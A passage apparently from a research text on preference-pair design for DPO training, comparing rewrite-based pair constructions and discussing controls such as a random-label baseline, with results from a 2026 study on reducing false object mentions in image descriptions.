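| Full rewrite | Original answer | All |
| Full rewrite | Version just before the last edit | One |
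| First edit | Original answer | One |

The first two rows have the same winners and the same number of pairs. If training on the second row gave a better policy than training on the first, the likely reason would be that its pairs differ in only one passage. The pairs in the third row also differ in one passage, but the winners in the second row are better. The reviser would have to correct the faults in random order, because otherwise the pairs in the second row would always differ in the last passage and those in the third row would always differ in the first. All three policies would also need the same starting model and training objective.

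A fourth policy, trained on pairs with winners and losers assigned at random, would show how much of the change comes from the training procedure. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) included such a control. Training with DPO on verified pairs reduced the share of false object mentions in image descriptions from 8.3% to 7.3%, while training on randomly labeled pairs reduced it to 8.2%. But the verified set was about 70% larger, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.
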